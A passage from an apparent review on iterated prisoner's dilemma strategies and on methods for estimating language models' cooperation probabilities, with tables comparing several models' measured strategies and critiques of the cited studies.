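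Among the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, win-stay lose-shift was the most common when cooperators gave up little payoff, accounting for 26.0% of the time against 10.9% for always defect. When cooperators gave up a lot, always defect rose to 26.6% and win-stay lose-shift fell to 7.8%, slightly above the 6.25% expected for each strategy if selection had no effect.

The partner conditions predict where win-stay lose-shift fails. In a donation game, win-stay lose-shift meets the pDD condition only if c is at most half the benefit. Baek and colleagues find the same threshold, because above it a constant defector earns more against win-stay lose-shift than it would from mutual cooperation. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 put win-stay lose-shift exactly at its threshold, so a simulation that uses them may give quite different results from one in which c is a small fraction of the benefit.

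Letting players randomise helped cooperation among reactive strategies when the cost of cooperating was low, because it made generous tit-for-tat possible. Among memory-one strategies, it didn't help at low costs, where win-stay lose-shift already worked best, but it could help at high costs.

LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak took a more mathematical approach in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. Adaptive dynamics assumes that everyone in a population plays nearly the same strategy, and that the population moves in small steps in the direction that most improves a mutant's payoff. They found that a population playing counting strategies, in which pCD equals pDC, continues to play counting strategies as it evolves. They could fully describe how such populations evolve, but could only partly describe how memory-one strategies evolve in general.

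The result means that a population with equal middle responses keeps them. It doesn't show that other populations move towards equality, so it isn't enough to explain why people play something like Breitmoser's semi-grim, which is a counting strategy.

Extortion does badly in a single population, even though extortioners win their matches. When two extortioners meet, each demands the larger surplus and both end up with none. *The Art of War* cites Adami and Hintze's finding that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution unless players can recognise whom they are facing. Generous strategies are an exception. According to Hilbe and colleagues, Stewart and Plotkin showed that when payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction, every zero-determinant strategy that resists invasion is generous. Extortion can also succeed when two separate populations play each other,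 such as hosts and symbionts. The population that evolves more slowly then becomes the extortioner, because its slowness works like a commitment not to back down.

How much cooperation evolves depends on the details of the simulation. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) treated the response probabilities as genes and found that populations settled on cooperation or defection depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and memory. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) describes cooperation as coming and going in cycles, so a simulation's average cooperation rate mostly reflects how long each phase lasts. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and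 found none that did well in all kinds.

### Players who move in turn

Most of these results are for games in which both players move at once. In many natural cases, such as animals grooming each other, the players take turns, and each sees the other's latest move before choosing.

The order of moves changes how players recover from errors. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* simulated turn-taking games with errors, using all the strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can play. The populations settled into one of three outcomes: everyone playing always defect, everyone playing GRIM, or a cooperative mixture of strategies in which Forgiver was the most common.

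Without errors, the order of moves alone doesn't affect which strategies are partners in the donation game. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, give the conditions for taking turns with a fixed benefit b and cost c:

pCC = 1

pCD ≤ 1 − pDD × c/(b − c)

pCD ≤ 1 − pDC × c/b

These are the same as the conditions for simultaneous moves, with the donation game's payoffs put in.

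The conditions change when the players' moves affect the benefit of cooperation. In Sun, Su and Wang's main example, the benefit is high after both players have cooperated and low after the latest mover has defected. Against someone who always cooperates, a constant defector receives the low benefit every turn, while a cooperator receives the high benefit minus the cost. If the two benefits differ by more than the cost, even always cooperating is a partner strategy, because defection lowers the benefit even when the other player doesn't punish it. In their simulations, populations cooperated 48% of the time under this rule, compared with 28% when the benefit was always high and 13% when it was always low.

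Taking turns still usually led to less cooperation than moving simultaneously in such changing environments. Sun, Su and Wang suggest this is because simultaneous players face the same conditions in each round, whereas a player who moves in turn can sometimes defect and leave the other to bear most of the damage.

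## Estimating the probabilities by asking a model about each outcome

To find out whether a language model plays a partner strategy, a researcher first needs the model's five probabilities. One way to get them is elicitation, in which the researcher describes each possible previous outcome to the model and asks for its next move, repeating the question many times. A model that nearly always cooperates might play hundreds of games against similar models without reaching mutual defection, but with elicitation the researcher can ask what it would do there. In a January 2026 study, Pal and colleagues used this procedure for most of their experiments.

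### The five questions

Every request starts with the same description of the game: the model is interacting with another agent over several rounds, and in each round both choose L or R without knowing the other's choice. L is the cooperative option, but the prompt doesn't label it that way.

The prompt then gives the payoffs in words, for example that both players get 3 points if both choose L. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also describes payoffs in words, citing a finding from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) that a model's answers depend less on the format when the payoffs are in sentences instead of a matrix. The prompt also states that the model's final reward is the total number of points it collects over all rounds.

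Only the next part differs between the five prompts. The prompt for p0 says that this is the first round. The prompt for pCD says that in the previous round the model chose L and the other agent chose R, so the model got 0 points and the other agent got 5. The prompts for pCC, pDC and pDD describe the other three outcomes in the same way. Each prompt ends with a request for a one-character answer.

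At 50 calls per question, this takes 250 calls per model and 1,250 for all five. The estimated probability is the share of calls that return L. GPT-5 chose L in 27 of 50 calls after exploiting the other agent, so its pDC is 0.54.

One-character answers are easy to count. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) has models answer B or Y, for blue and yellow, and repeats the request whenever a model returns anything else. But a one-character answer doesn't show why the model chose it. A model that picks L after DC might be making amends or just copying the other agent's L.

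A model may still recognise the game despite the neutral labels, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the best known in the field. It may then be recalling a strategy from its training data instead of working one out. L was also the cooperative option in every experiment, and the prompt always listed it first. Pal and colleagues report no run with the labels swapped, so a model with a general preference for L, or for whichever option comes first, would look more cooperative than it is.

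### What the five models answered

OpenAI released the oldest of the models, GPT-4o, in May 2024 and the newest, GPT-5, in August 2025. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published newer models' answers to the five questions, so the results may not hold for current models.

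| Model | (p0, pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) | Closest named strategy | pCC − pCD | pDC − pDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | Forgiver | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (0.82, 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | GRIM | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | (1, 1, 0, 0.54, 1) | Forgiver | 1 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (1, 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | Generous tit-for-tat | 0.74 | 0.42 |

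All five models cooperated in every call after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama defected in every call after being exploited. They differed mostly in what they did after defecting themselves. After mutual defection, every model except GPT-4o cooperated at least 42% of the time, compared with about 10% for Breitmoser's average human player. After being exploited, people cooperate about 30% of the time, and only Llama came close to that.

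The last two columns give the two halves of the partner effect, after the model's own cooperation and after its own defection. Claude and GPT-4o have the same pair of values. After its own defection, Claude always cooperates and GPT-4o never does, so the partner's last move makes no difference for either model. For Gemini and GPT-5, the second value is negative, as it is for win-stay lose-shift. Only Llama cooperates more after a partner's cooperation in both cases, so it comes closest of the five to treating others as they have treated it.

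The strategy names in the table are approximate. Pal and colleagues match each vector to a named strategy by rounding its probabilities at about 0.5, but they apply the threshold flexibly. They describe Gemini as close to win-stay lose-shift in the baseline and close to GRIM in a later experiment, although its pDD is 0.42 in both and its other responses are nearly the same.

With the usual payoffs, all five vectors are partner strategies in an endless game. This includes Gemini's, even though Gemini defects in the first round in 18% of calls. Two copies of Gemini eventually reach mutual cooperation and stay there, so the few rounds before that don't change their average payoff in an endless game.

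At a stopping probability of 0.01, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama are still equilibria. Claude's strategy fails because it is Forgiver, and GPT-5's, which has the same pCD and pDD, fails for the same reason. Gemini's fails because its early defections now affect the average payoff. A copy of Gemini's strategy earns 2.96 points a round against the original, while Claude's strategy earns 2.98.

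The strategies of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini fail narrowly. Out of a million random memory-one opponents, about 2% earned more against Claude's strategy than a copy of Claude would. The figure was 0.8% for GPT-5 and below 0.01% for Gemini. Llama's strategy passes with some margin. Under the conditions for a game that can end, it remains a partner up to a stopping probability of about 0.115, at which games last roughly nine rounds on average.

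Against a player who always defects in a very long game, Gemini and GPT-5 would cooperate in these shares of rounds:

Gemini: x = 0.42 / (1 − 0 + 0.42) ≈ 0.30

GPT-5: x = 1 / (1 − 0 + 1) = 0.5

The defector would average about 2.2 points a round against Gemini and 3 against GPT-5. Llama, at 43%, falls between them, because GPT-5 returns to cooperation after every mutual defection.

### When the game may end sooner

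In the baseline, the prompt says only that the interaction lasts "several rounds". Pal and colleagues then added a line giving the probability that the interaction would end after each round, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. They expected the models to cooperate less as this probability rose, or at least not more.

GPT-5 came closest to this. After exploiting the other agent, it cooperated in 86% of calls at w = 0.01, 84% at 0.1, 78% at 0.2 and 18% at 0.5. After mutual defection, its cooperation stayed near 100% up to w = 0.2, then fell to 64% at 0.5. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as w rose. Claude played Forgiver every time, even at w = 0.5, where a constant defector would earn about 3.67 points a round against it.

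GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell across the four values of w, but it isn't clear by how much, because two tables in the supplement disagree. The table of raw counts gives 34%, 34%, 60% and 26%, and the table of estimated strategies gives 82%, 26%, 54% and 56%. Gemini's figures also differ between the two tables. By either table's figures, GPT-4o's strategy is a partner at the three lower values of w but not at 0.5.

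Llama played GRIM, or very nearly, at all four values, so it was a partner at each of them. It hadn't played GRIM in the baseline, where the prompt used the phrase "several rounds". After exploiting the other agent, it cooperated in 49 of 50 calls in the baseline, and in none when the prompt included a 1% chance of ending. A 1% chance means a hundred rounds on average, which gives little reason to cooperate less. Mentioning the probability at all affected Llama much more than raising it from 1% to 50%.

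GPT-4, an older model, reacted even more strongly. Pal and colleagues report that Akata and colleagues found it defected in every round once they told it that the game might end, however small the chance. GPT-4o cooperated in the first round in all 50 calls at every value of w.

### When cooperating costs more

In another set of experiments, Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs by setting x to each whole number from 0 to 10. Each player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator, and x for mutual defection. This is a donation game with a benefit of 10 and a cost of x, with x points added to every payoff. At x = 0 a player gives up no points by cooperating, and at x = 10 mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation.

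The table shows how often each model cooperated after mutual defection, for some of these costs.

| Model | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 9 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 34% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 94% | 74% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 96% | 100% | 86% | 38% | 26% |

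Most models stopped trying to restart cooperation as the cost of cooperating rose. Claude again played Forgiver at every cost up to 9 and changed only when there was no longer a dilemma. Forgiver is a partner in a donation game only if the cost is at most half the benefit, so from x = 6 onwards a constant defector does better against Claude than a cooperator. At x = 9, the defector would alternate between 19 and 9 points and average 14, compared with 10 for cooperating. GPT-4o's move towards GRIM kept it a partner in the endless game at every cost from 1 to 8.

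Llama's responses to being exploited are hard to explain by incentives. It cooperated in 100% of calls at x = 0, 26% at x = 2, 60% at x = 3, 10% at x = 5 and 44% at x = 8. At x = 10, when cooperation no longer makes the pair better off, it cooperated in 94%. The jump at x = 3 was large enough that Llama no longer counted as a partner, though it did again at x = 4.

Changing x also changes the numbers in the prompt, and a model may react to those numbers for reasons unrelated to the size of the temptation. Testing the same incentives with all the payoffs doubled would help separate the two effects.

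### Adding one sentence

Pal and colleagues also ran the baseline with each of nine sentences added to the prompt, one at a time. Two of them changed the vectors as follows.

| Model | "Think about winning" | "Be a saint" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (0, 0.18, 0, 0, 0.04) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| GPT-4o | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
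| GPT-5 | (0.98, 1, 0, 0.14, 0.38) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0.98, 1) |

Three words were enough to turn Claude from Forgiver into a constant defector or a constant cooperator. Llama's behavior changed least, and telling it to be a saint made it less cooperative after it was exploited. It cooperated in 13 of 50 such calls in the baseline, but in none when told to be a saint.

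The most telling of the nine sentences may be "Maximize your own number of points", because it changed how some models played even though the baseline prompt already defines the reward as the total number of points. With this sentence, Claude always defected, while Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and then in fewer than a third of calls. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and continued to cooperate.

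The sentence also had the opposite of its intended effect. When Pal and colleagues calculated how the five strategies would score against each other and against copies of themselves, Claude's average fell from almost 3 points a round in the baseline to 1.36. Llama, which now played GRIM, had the highest average, 1.79.

When told to consider the other agent, the models mostly played Forgiver or a more generous strategy. When asked to think about fair outcomes, Gemini, Claude and Llama all cooperated in every call after mutual defection. After being exploited, however, Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 calls, while Claude and Llama cooperated in none.

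"Play like a pro" doesn't clearly suggest either cooperation or competition. It had little effect on GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the number of calls in which Claude cooperated after exploiting the other agent fell from 50 to 5, and for Llama it fell from 49 to 0.

This sensitivity makes it hard to describe a model's strategy without giving the prompt that produced it. It also complicates comparisons between studies, because many experimenters instruct the model, in some form, to maximise points. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, for example, the models' task is to maximise their payoff over 100 rounds. A low cooperation rate under such a prompt may come from the instruction.

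### Single rounds and ten-round games

A reciprocal player should cooperate less when no more rounds will follow. To test whether the models do this, Pal and colleagues removed every mention of further rounds and added that the model would not interact with the other agent again. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then defected in all 50 calls, Gemini cooperated in 8, and Llama cooperated in all 50.

The first three models therefore seem to open with cooperation in the repeated game because there are later rounds. Llama's opening move gives no evidence of this, since Llama makes the same move when the other agent can never respond. A preference for the letter L would also explain Llama's move, which is one reason to repeat the run with the labels swapped.

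In the ten-round games, each pair of models played once with each version of the prompt. GPT-5 beat each of the other models 32 points to 27 by defecting in the known last round. When GPT-5 played itself, both copies defected in round ten and scored 28 points each.

Claude and GPT-4o always defected in the single-round game but cooperated in the last round of the ten-round game, although no further rounds follow in either case. The ten-round prompt gave the length of the game and the number of the current round, but did not say that it was the last. The models may have failed to infer this, or nine rounds of cooperation may have made them more likely to cooperate again. Testing the tenth round after a history of mutual defection, or with a prompt that says it is the last, would help to distinguish these explanations.

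### Tournaments between the measured strategies

Pal and colleagues used the vectors to calculate tournaments for 15 experiments without a competitive or cooperative framing. They report in the main text that Claude won 12 when games between copies of the same model count, but their detailed results in the supplement show Claude first or joint first in only seven. GPT-4o and Gemini each came first in three, and GPT-5 and Llama each won at least one.

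GPT-5 won the baseline tournament, but its lead was too small to mean much. Summed over five opponents, GPT-5 scored 14.9793 and Claude 14.9792, while Gemini came last with 14.55. Four of the models open with cooperation and never defect first, so they earn exactly 3 points a round against each other. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how well each of them recovers when Gemini opens with defection.

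Forgiver did worse when cooperating meant giving up a larger payoff. At x = 4, Gemini opened with defection in 13 of 50 calls and in later rounds cooperated only after mutual cooperation. After Gemini opens with defection, Claude's strategy cooperates every second round and is exploited each time it does, while GPT-4o's strategy, which won, nearly always defects. At x = 9, Gemini opened with defection in 90% of calls and came first, with Claude last. So Forgiver does well in the tournaments mainly when its opponents also tend to cooperate.

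### Asking about two rounds at once

Suzuki and Arita asked a model about every possible history before Pal and colleagues did. Their paper, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model* (2024), covered the last two rounds and used Meta's older model Llama 2. According to Pal and colleagues, Suzuki and Arita gave each simulated player a personality in about ten words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals". They then asked the model about each of the 16 two-round histories 50 times, which takes 800 calls per personality.

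Suzuki and Arita used the resulting probabilities to simulate games, starting from two arbitrary rounds. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring, who inherited their parent's description. Sometimes Suzuki and Arita also asked a language model to rewrite the description to sound slightly more or less cooperative. The population often got stuck in defection, but cooperative descriptions kept reappearing.

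In this design, the estimated probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt as much as on the model, which is consistent with Pal and colleagues' finding that a single sentence strongly changed their models' answers.

### Asking for the whole strategy as code

A researcher can also let the model choose what to remember. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in ordinary language, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into Python programs. They did this because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their moves, and because people can read and test a program before anyone uses it.

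They asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and tried three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly. The second had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The third disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. Even then, the strategies looked like ones from game theory, which supports the suspicion that these models recognise the prisoner's dilemma even when the wording is neutral.

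Many of the programs were not memory-one strategies. Some looked for repeating patterns in the opponent's moves, and Claude's programs often compared the two players' running totals.

GPT-4o appears in both studies. Willis and colleagues describe the neutral and cooperative strategies as opening with cooperation and then broadly following tit-for-tat. When asked about single outcomes, GPT-4o played GRIM, which defects after DC, whereas tit-for-tat cooperates. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and "broadly" covers a lot of variation, but it suggests that a model's written plan may not match the moves it chooses one at a time.

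The programs also made it easy to test the effect of mistakes. With the default prompt, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points a round against each other. When Willis and colleagues reversed 10% of moves at random, the average fell to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players would get. The average for ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only to 2.62.

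In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models. He describes the protocol as identical, though each model now translated its own strategies into code, instead of ChatGPT-4o doing it. Cooperative strategies still cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. With the default prompt and no noise, the cooperation rates of aggressive strategies varied much more.

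| Model | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 30% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6% | 2.5% |

In the figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies cooperated more with cooperative opponents than with aggressive ones, while its predecessor's did the reverse. This contradicts Zúñiga Bolívar's statement that the newer model closely mirrors the older one here.

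Both studies then let the strategies compete in a population of 12 players, who copied successful players until everyone had the same attitude. With equal numbers of each attitude at the start and no noise, aggressive players took over in 2% to 27% of runs for the newer models, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. Cooperation lost most of its advantage when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong. Aggressive players then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

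The extension gives some evidence about newer models, but it doesn't replace repeating the five questions. The researchers told the models which attitude to adopt, so the results show how well a model can write an aggressive or cooperative strategy, but are weaker evidence of what it does without being told.

### From a described situation to a real game

If a game program shows the model only the last round, using the exact wording of the five questions, the measured probabilities apply directly to the game. Most real games give the model other information or word the request differently, so the probabilities may not apply to them.

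*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, has models play 30 rounds against fixed opponents and shows them the last ten, which is enough history for a model to try to infer which opponent it faces. The paper tracks the probability the model assigns, after each sentence of its reasoning, to the opponent always cooperating. If that probability gets close to 1, the model could start to exploit the opponent after a long run of mutual cooperation, and the single question about CC would not reveal this.

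*The Memory Curse* (2026) varies how many recent rounds the model sees and links longer recall to weaker cooperation. If that holds generally, answers based on one round overstate how cooperative a model will be in a long game. But the paper's prompt also asks the model to reason before it answers and to maximise its total payoff, so the results aren't directly comparable with one-character answers to a prompt that asks for neither.

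Small changes in wording can change how often a model cooperates, even when the information is almost the same. In their two-round experiment, Pal and colleagues described a single earlier outcome as having happened in the first round rather than in "the previous round". After mutual defection, Llama's cooperation rose from 28 calls to 50, and Gemini's fell from 21 to 4.

The questions can also describe a past that the model would not have produced. GPT-4o opens with cooperation and never defects after mutual cooperation, so in a game without errors it would reach DC only after its partner had defected in an earlier round. The question about DC omits that earlier round and includes only the model's defection against a cooperator, which could have been retaliation or an unprovoked attempt to gain.

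The ten-round games are a weak test of most responses, but they test Gemini's opening move. Gemini opened 12 times across the two versions, counting both copies when it played itself, and cooperated every time. If its probability of cooperating were 0.82, as in the baseline, this would happen about 9% of the time, so these games don't rule out 0.82. The prompts also differed, since one used "several rounds" and the others gave a number.

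Za, Panos and Čuhel raise the same doubt about behavioural tests in general. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, they analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and argue that current evaluations give limited guidance on the risks of deployment.

A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could have a model play a programmed opponent that defects often enough to produce all four outcomes, once with only the last round in the prompt and once with the full history. They could then compare how often the model cooperates after each outcome with its answers to the five questions. If the rates match the answers in the short-prompt games but not in the full-history ones, the extra history causes the mismatch.

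## Estimating the probabilities from records of play

If you have a record of someone's games, you can estimate their five probabilities by counting what they did after each outcome. Unlike elicitation, counting doesn't require specially written questions, so it works on any record of moves, including those of people and animals. It also measures what the player does in a real game rather than a described one.

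### Counting moves

To estimate pCD, find every round that ended in CD and led to another round. The estimate is the share of those next rounds in which the player cooperated:

estimated pCD = cooperative moves after CD / visits to CD

The same method gives estimates of the other three response probabilities. The estimate of p0 is the fraction of games that the player opened with cooperation.

Here is a ten-round game.

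| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Other player | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |
| Outcome | CC | CC | CD | DC | CC | CD | CD | DD | DC | CC |

The player reached CD in rounds 3, 6 and 7, and then played D, C and D, so the estimate of pCD is 1/3.

| Outcome | Visits | Cooperative next moves | Estimate |
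|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CD | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| DC | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DD | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Round 10 doesn't count as a visit because no move follows it. Counts from several games are added together, but the last round of one game doesn't count as the round before the next game's opening.

The player opened with cooperation, so the full estimate is (1, 1, 1/3, 1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat with a generosity of 1/3 differs from this only in pDD, which rests on a single observation. That strategy would also have defected there with probability 2/3, so the record hardly counts against it.

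For a memory-one player, these fractions are also the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed moves most probable. Such a player decides each move after CD independently and with the same probability, so the chance of playing D, C and D is

(1 − pCD) × pCD × (1 − pCD)

This is 0.081 if pCD is 0.1, 0.125 if it is 0.5, and 0.148 if it is 1/3, which is the maximum. With k cooperative moves in n visits, the probability is pCD^k × (1 − pCD)^(n − k). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

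k/pCD = (n − k)/(1 − pCD)

and therefore pCD = k/n. Each of the five probabilities appears in its own part of the calculation, so you can estimate them separately. The other player's moves don't depend on any of the five once the history is known, so the result holds however the other player decides and however much they remember. If n is zero, every value of pCD fits the record equally well.

### Seven tournaments with language models

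In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used this method on almost 32,000 moves by language models. They ran seven tournaments of five phases each. In every phase, all the players met each other, and strategies that scored well could get more copies in the next phase. Six of the tournaments started with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The seventh started with four copies each of three language models, a player that moves at random, and a Bayesian program that tries to identify which of four simple strategies its opponent is using.

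Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and lasted at most 30 rounds. The prompt contained the usual payoffs, the stopping probability, up to 20 past rounds and an instruction to maximise total score. The model wrote a short explanation before choosing C or D.

The table shows the conditional frequencies from the three-model tournament, with the partner effect and own-move effect that follow from them.

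| Player | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Partner effect | Own-move effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian program | 0.996 | 0.036 | 0.480 | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

All three models nearly always continued mutual cooperation, but they reacted differently to being exploited. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9%, compared with about 30% for the average person in Breitmoser's data. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such a set of four frequencies a "strategic fingerprint" and describe Claude as the most forgiving of the three and Gemini as the most ruthless.

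### Outcomes that players rarely reach

Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8% of its moves in this tournament, so the estimates of its pDC and pDD are based only on what it did after the other 4.2%. The table of fingerprints gives no visit counts, so readers can't tell whether a frequency is based on ten visits or a thousand.

The problem is worst in the tournament with a 75% chance of stopping. Only about a quarter of the moves follow an earlier round, and the rest are opening moves, which contain no information about reciprocity. GPT-4o mini made 194 moves. It never defected first, and whenever it retaliated, the match ended before it could move again, so there is no estimate for its pDC or pDD. Its estimated pCD is 0.167 and it retaliated five times, so it must have had only six chances to respond to being exploited.

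The model defected after five of the six times it was exploited. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its behaviour as a collapse into "pure, unconditional cooperation", but the cooperation looks unconditional only because the model's opponents rarely got a second move.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates for all four responses in the same tournament are zero, including pCC. It cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves, and the four zeros mean that these were all opening moves. It can't have reached mutual cooperation often, so the zero for pCC is based on few observations. The claim that Gemini turned to defection when the game was likely to end immediately has much better support, because it depends mainly on the many opening moves.

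Selection between phases made the shortage worse by removing the opponents that produced the rarer outcomes. In the three-model tournament, the number of random players fell from four to one after the first phase, and none were left by the fourth phase. Most of the remaining players cooperated with each other.

### The histories behind each outcome

A player may respond differently to the same outcome depending on what happened earlier. If so, the estimate depends on the opponents, because their play determines which histories lead to that outcome.

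Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. It cooperates after every CD against an opponent who defects every second round. If the opponent always defects, it reaches CD twice, cooperates after the first and defects after the second, and then stays in DD. Its estimated pCD is therefore 1 in the first game and 1/2 in the second, although it follows the same rule in both.

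In the tournaments with a 10% chance of stopping, GPT-4o mini's estimated pCD varied similarly. It was 0.155 against mostly classic strategies, 0.234 when Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting a random player back into the population, and 0.473 in the three-model tournament. They interpret the rise from 0.155 to 0.234 as the model becoming more forgiving in a noisy environment. A fixed rule that uses more than the last round could also produce this rise, because it can respond differently to an isolated defection by a player who usually cooperates than to a tenth defection in a row, and how often each occurs depends on the opponents.

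The models' explanations suggest that they used earlier rounds. In one match, GPT-4o mini counted how often each player had cooperated and defected, wrote that its opponent had defected five times in a row, and then defected. A written explanation may not reflect what caused the move, but the model had the earlier rounds in its prompt and referred to them.

The Bayesian program is a useful comparison because its rule is known. It estimates which strategy its opponent is probably using and plays the best response. The program's description mentions no randomness, so its pDC of 0.48 presumably comes not from random choice but from returning to cooperation when it thought it was facing tit-for-tat and continuing to exploit opponents that it thought would always cooperate.

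Pal and colleagues object to the method for this reason. If a model sees the whole history, they argue, the four frequencies describe its behaviour in particular games, not its strategy. The frequencies may not let you calculate how the model would do against a new opponent, as a strategy would, because a new opponent can produce different histories.

The objection has less force when a frequency is close to 0 or 1. In the tournament with a 25% chance of stopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after only 1.7% of the rounds in which it was exploited. Even if it forgave only after one kind of history, which made up a tenth of those cases, it would have forgiven at most 17% of the time after that history. So it rarely forgave, whatever had happened before. A frequency of 0.473 is much harder to interpret, because the model might have been randomising or following a strict rule that depends on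 earlier rounds.

Press and Dyson's result implies that, in a very long game against a memory-one opponent, a memory-one player with the model's four frequencies would get the same average score as the model. The frequencies can also show differences between models that faced the same opponents, though each model's own moves affect the histories it encounters. If a prompt includes only the last round and doesn't give the round number, the model has no earlier history to respond to, so the objection doesn't apply.

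### Fitting named strategies

A researcher can also ask which strategies on a list best explain the record, instead of estimating five numbers. The economists Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced the standard method for this, strategy frequency estimation, in 2011. It compares each move with the one a listed strategy prescribes after the same history, and treats any difference as a slip.

For the ten-round game above, a slip rate of 10% gives the following results.

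| Strategy | Rounds that don't match | Probability of the player's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7 | 0.039 |
| Forgiver | 7, 9 | 0.0043 |
| Always cooperate | 4, 8, 9 | 0.00048 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5, 7, 9, 10 | 0.00005 |

Each extra mismatch makes the record nine times less probable, so tit-for-tat fits best. For a group of players, the method assumes that each follows one strategy on the list, though nobody knows which. The probability of a player's record is the average of its probabilities under each strategy, weighted by that strategy's share of the players. Multiplying the results for all the players gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the shares and the slip rate that make it largest.

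The method makes better use of short games than counting does, because it combines evidence from all the outcomes to distinguish between a few candidate strategies. But it can only identify strategies on its list. If the list has no generous strategy, a generous player may be classified as a tit-for-tat player who makes many slips. A high slip rate is often the only sign that the player's strategy is missing from the list.

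In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) used a version of this method taken from Romero and Rosokha. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. The strategies they scored included always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, GRIM, win-stay lose-shift and random play, but not Forgiver or generous tit-for-tat. They say that a model's scores for the different strategies don't have to add up to 1, so the scores are best read as measures of similarity, not shares of a population.

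Llama 3 was closest to GRIM throughout. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to GRIM against opponents who often defected, but closest to Always Cooperate against opponents who cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time against every opponent that ever defected, but nearly 100% of the time against one that always cooperated. A GRIM player would show the same apparently sudden change in behaviour. In a 100-round game against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, it would cooperate for about ten rounds on average and then defect for the rest.

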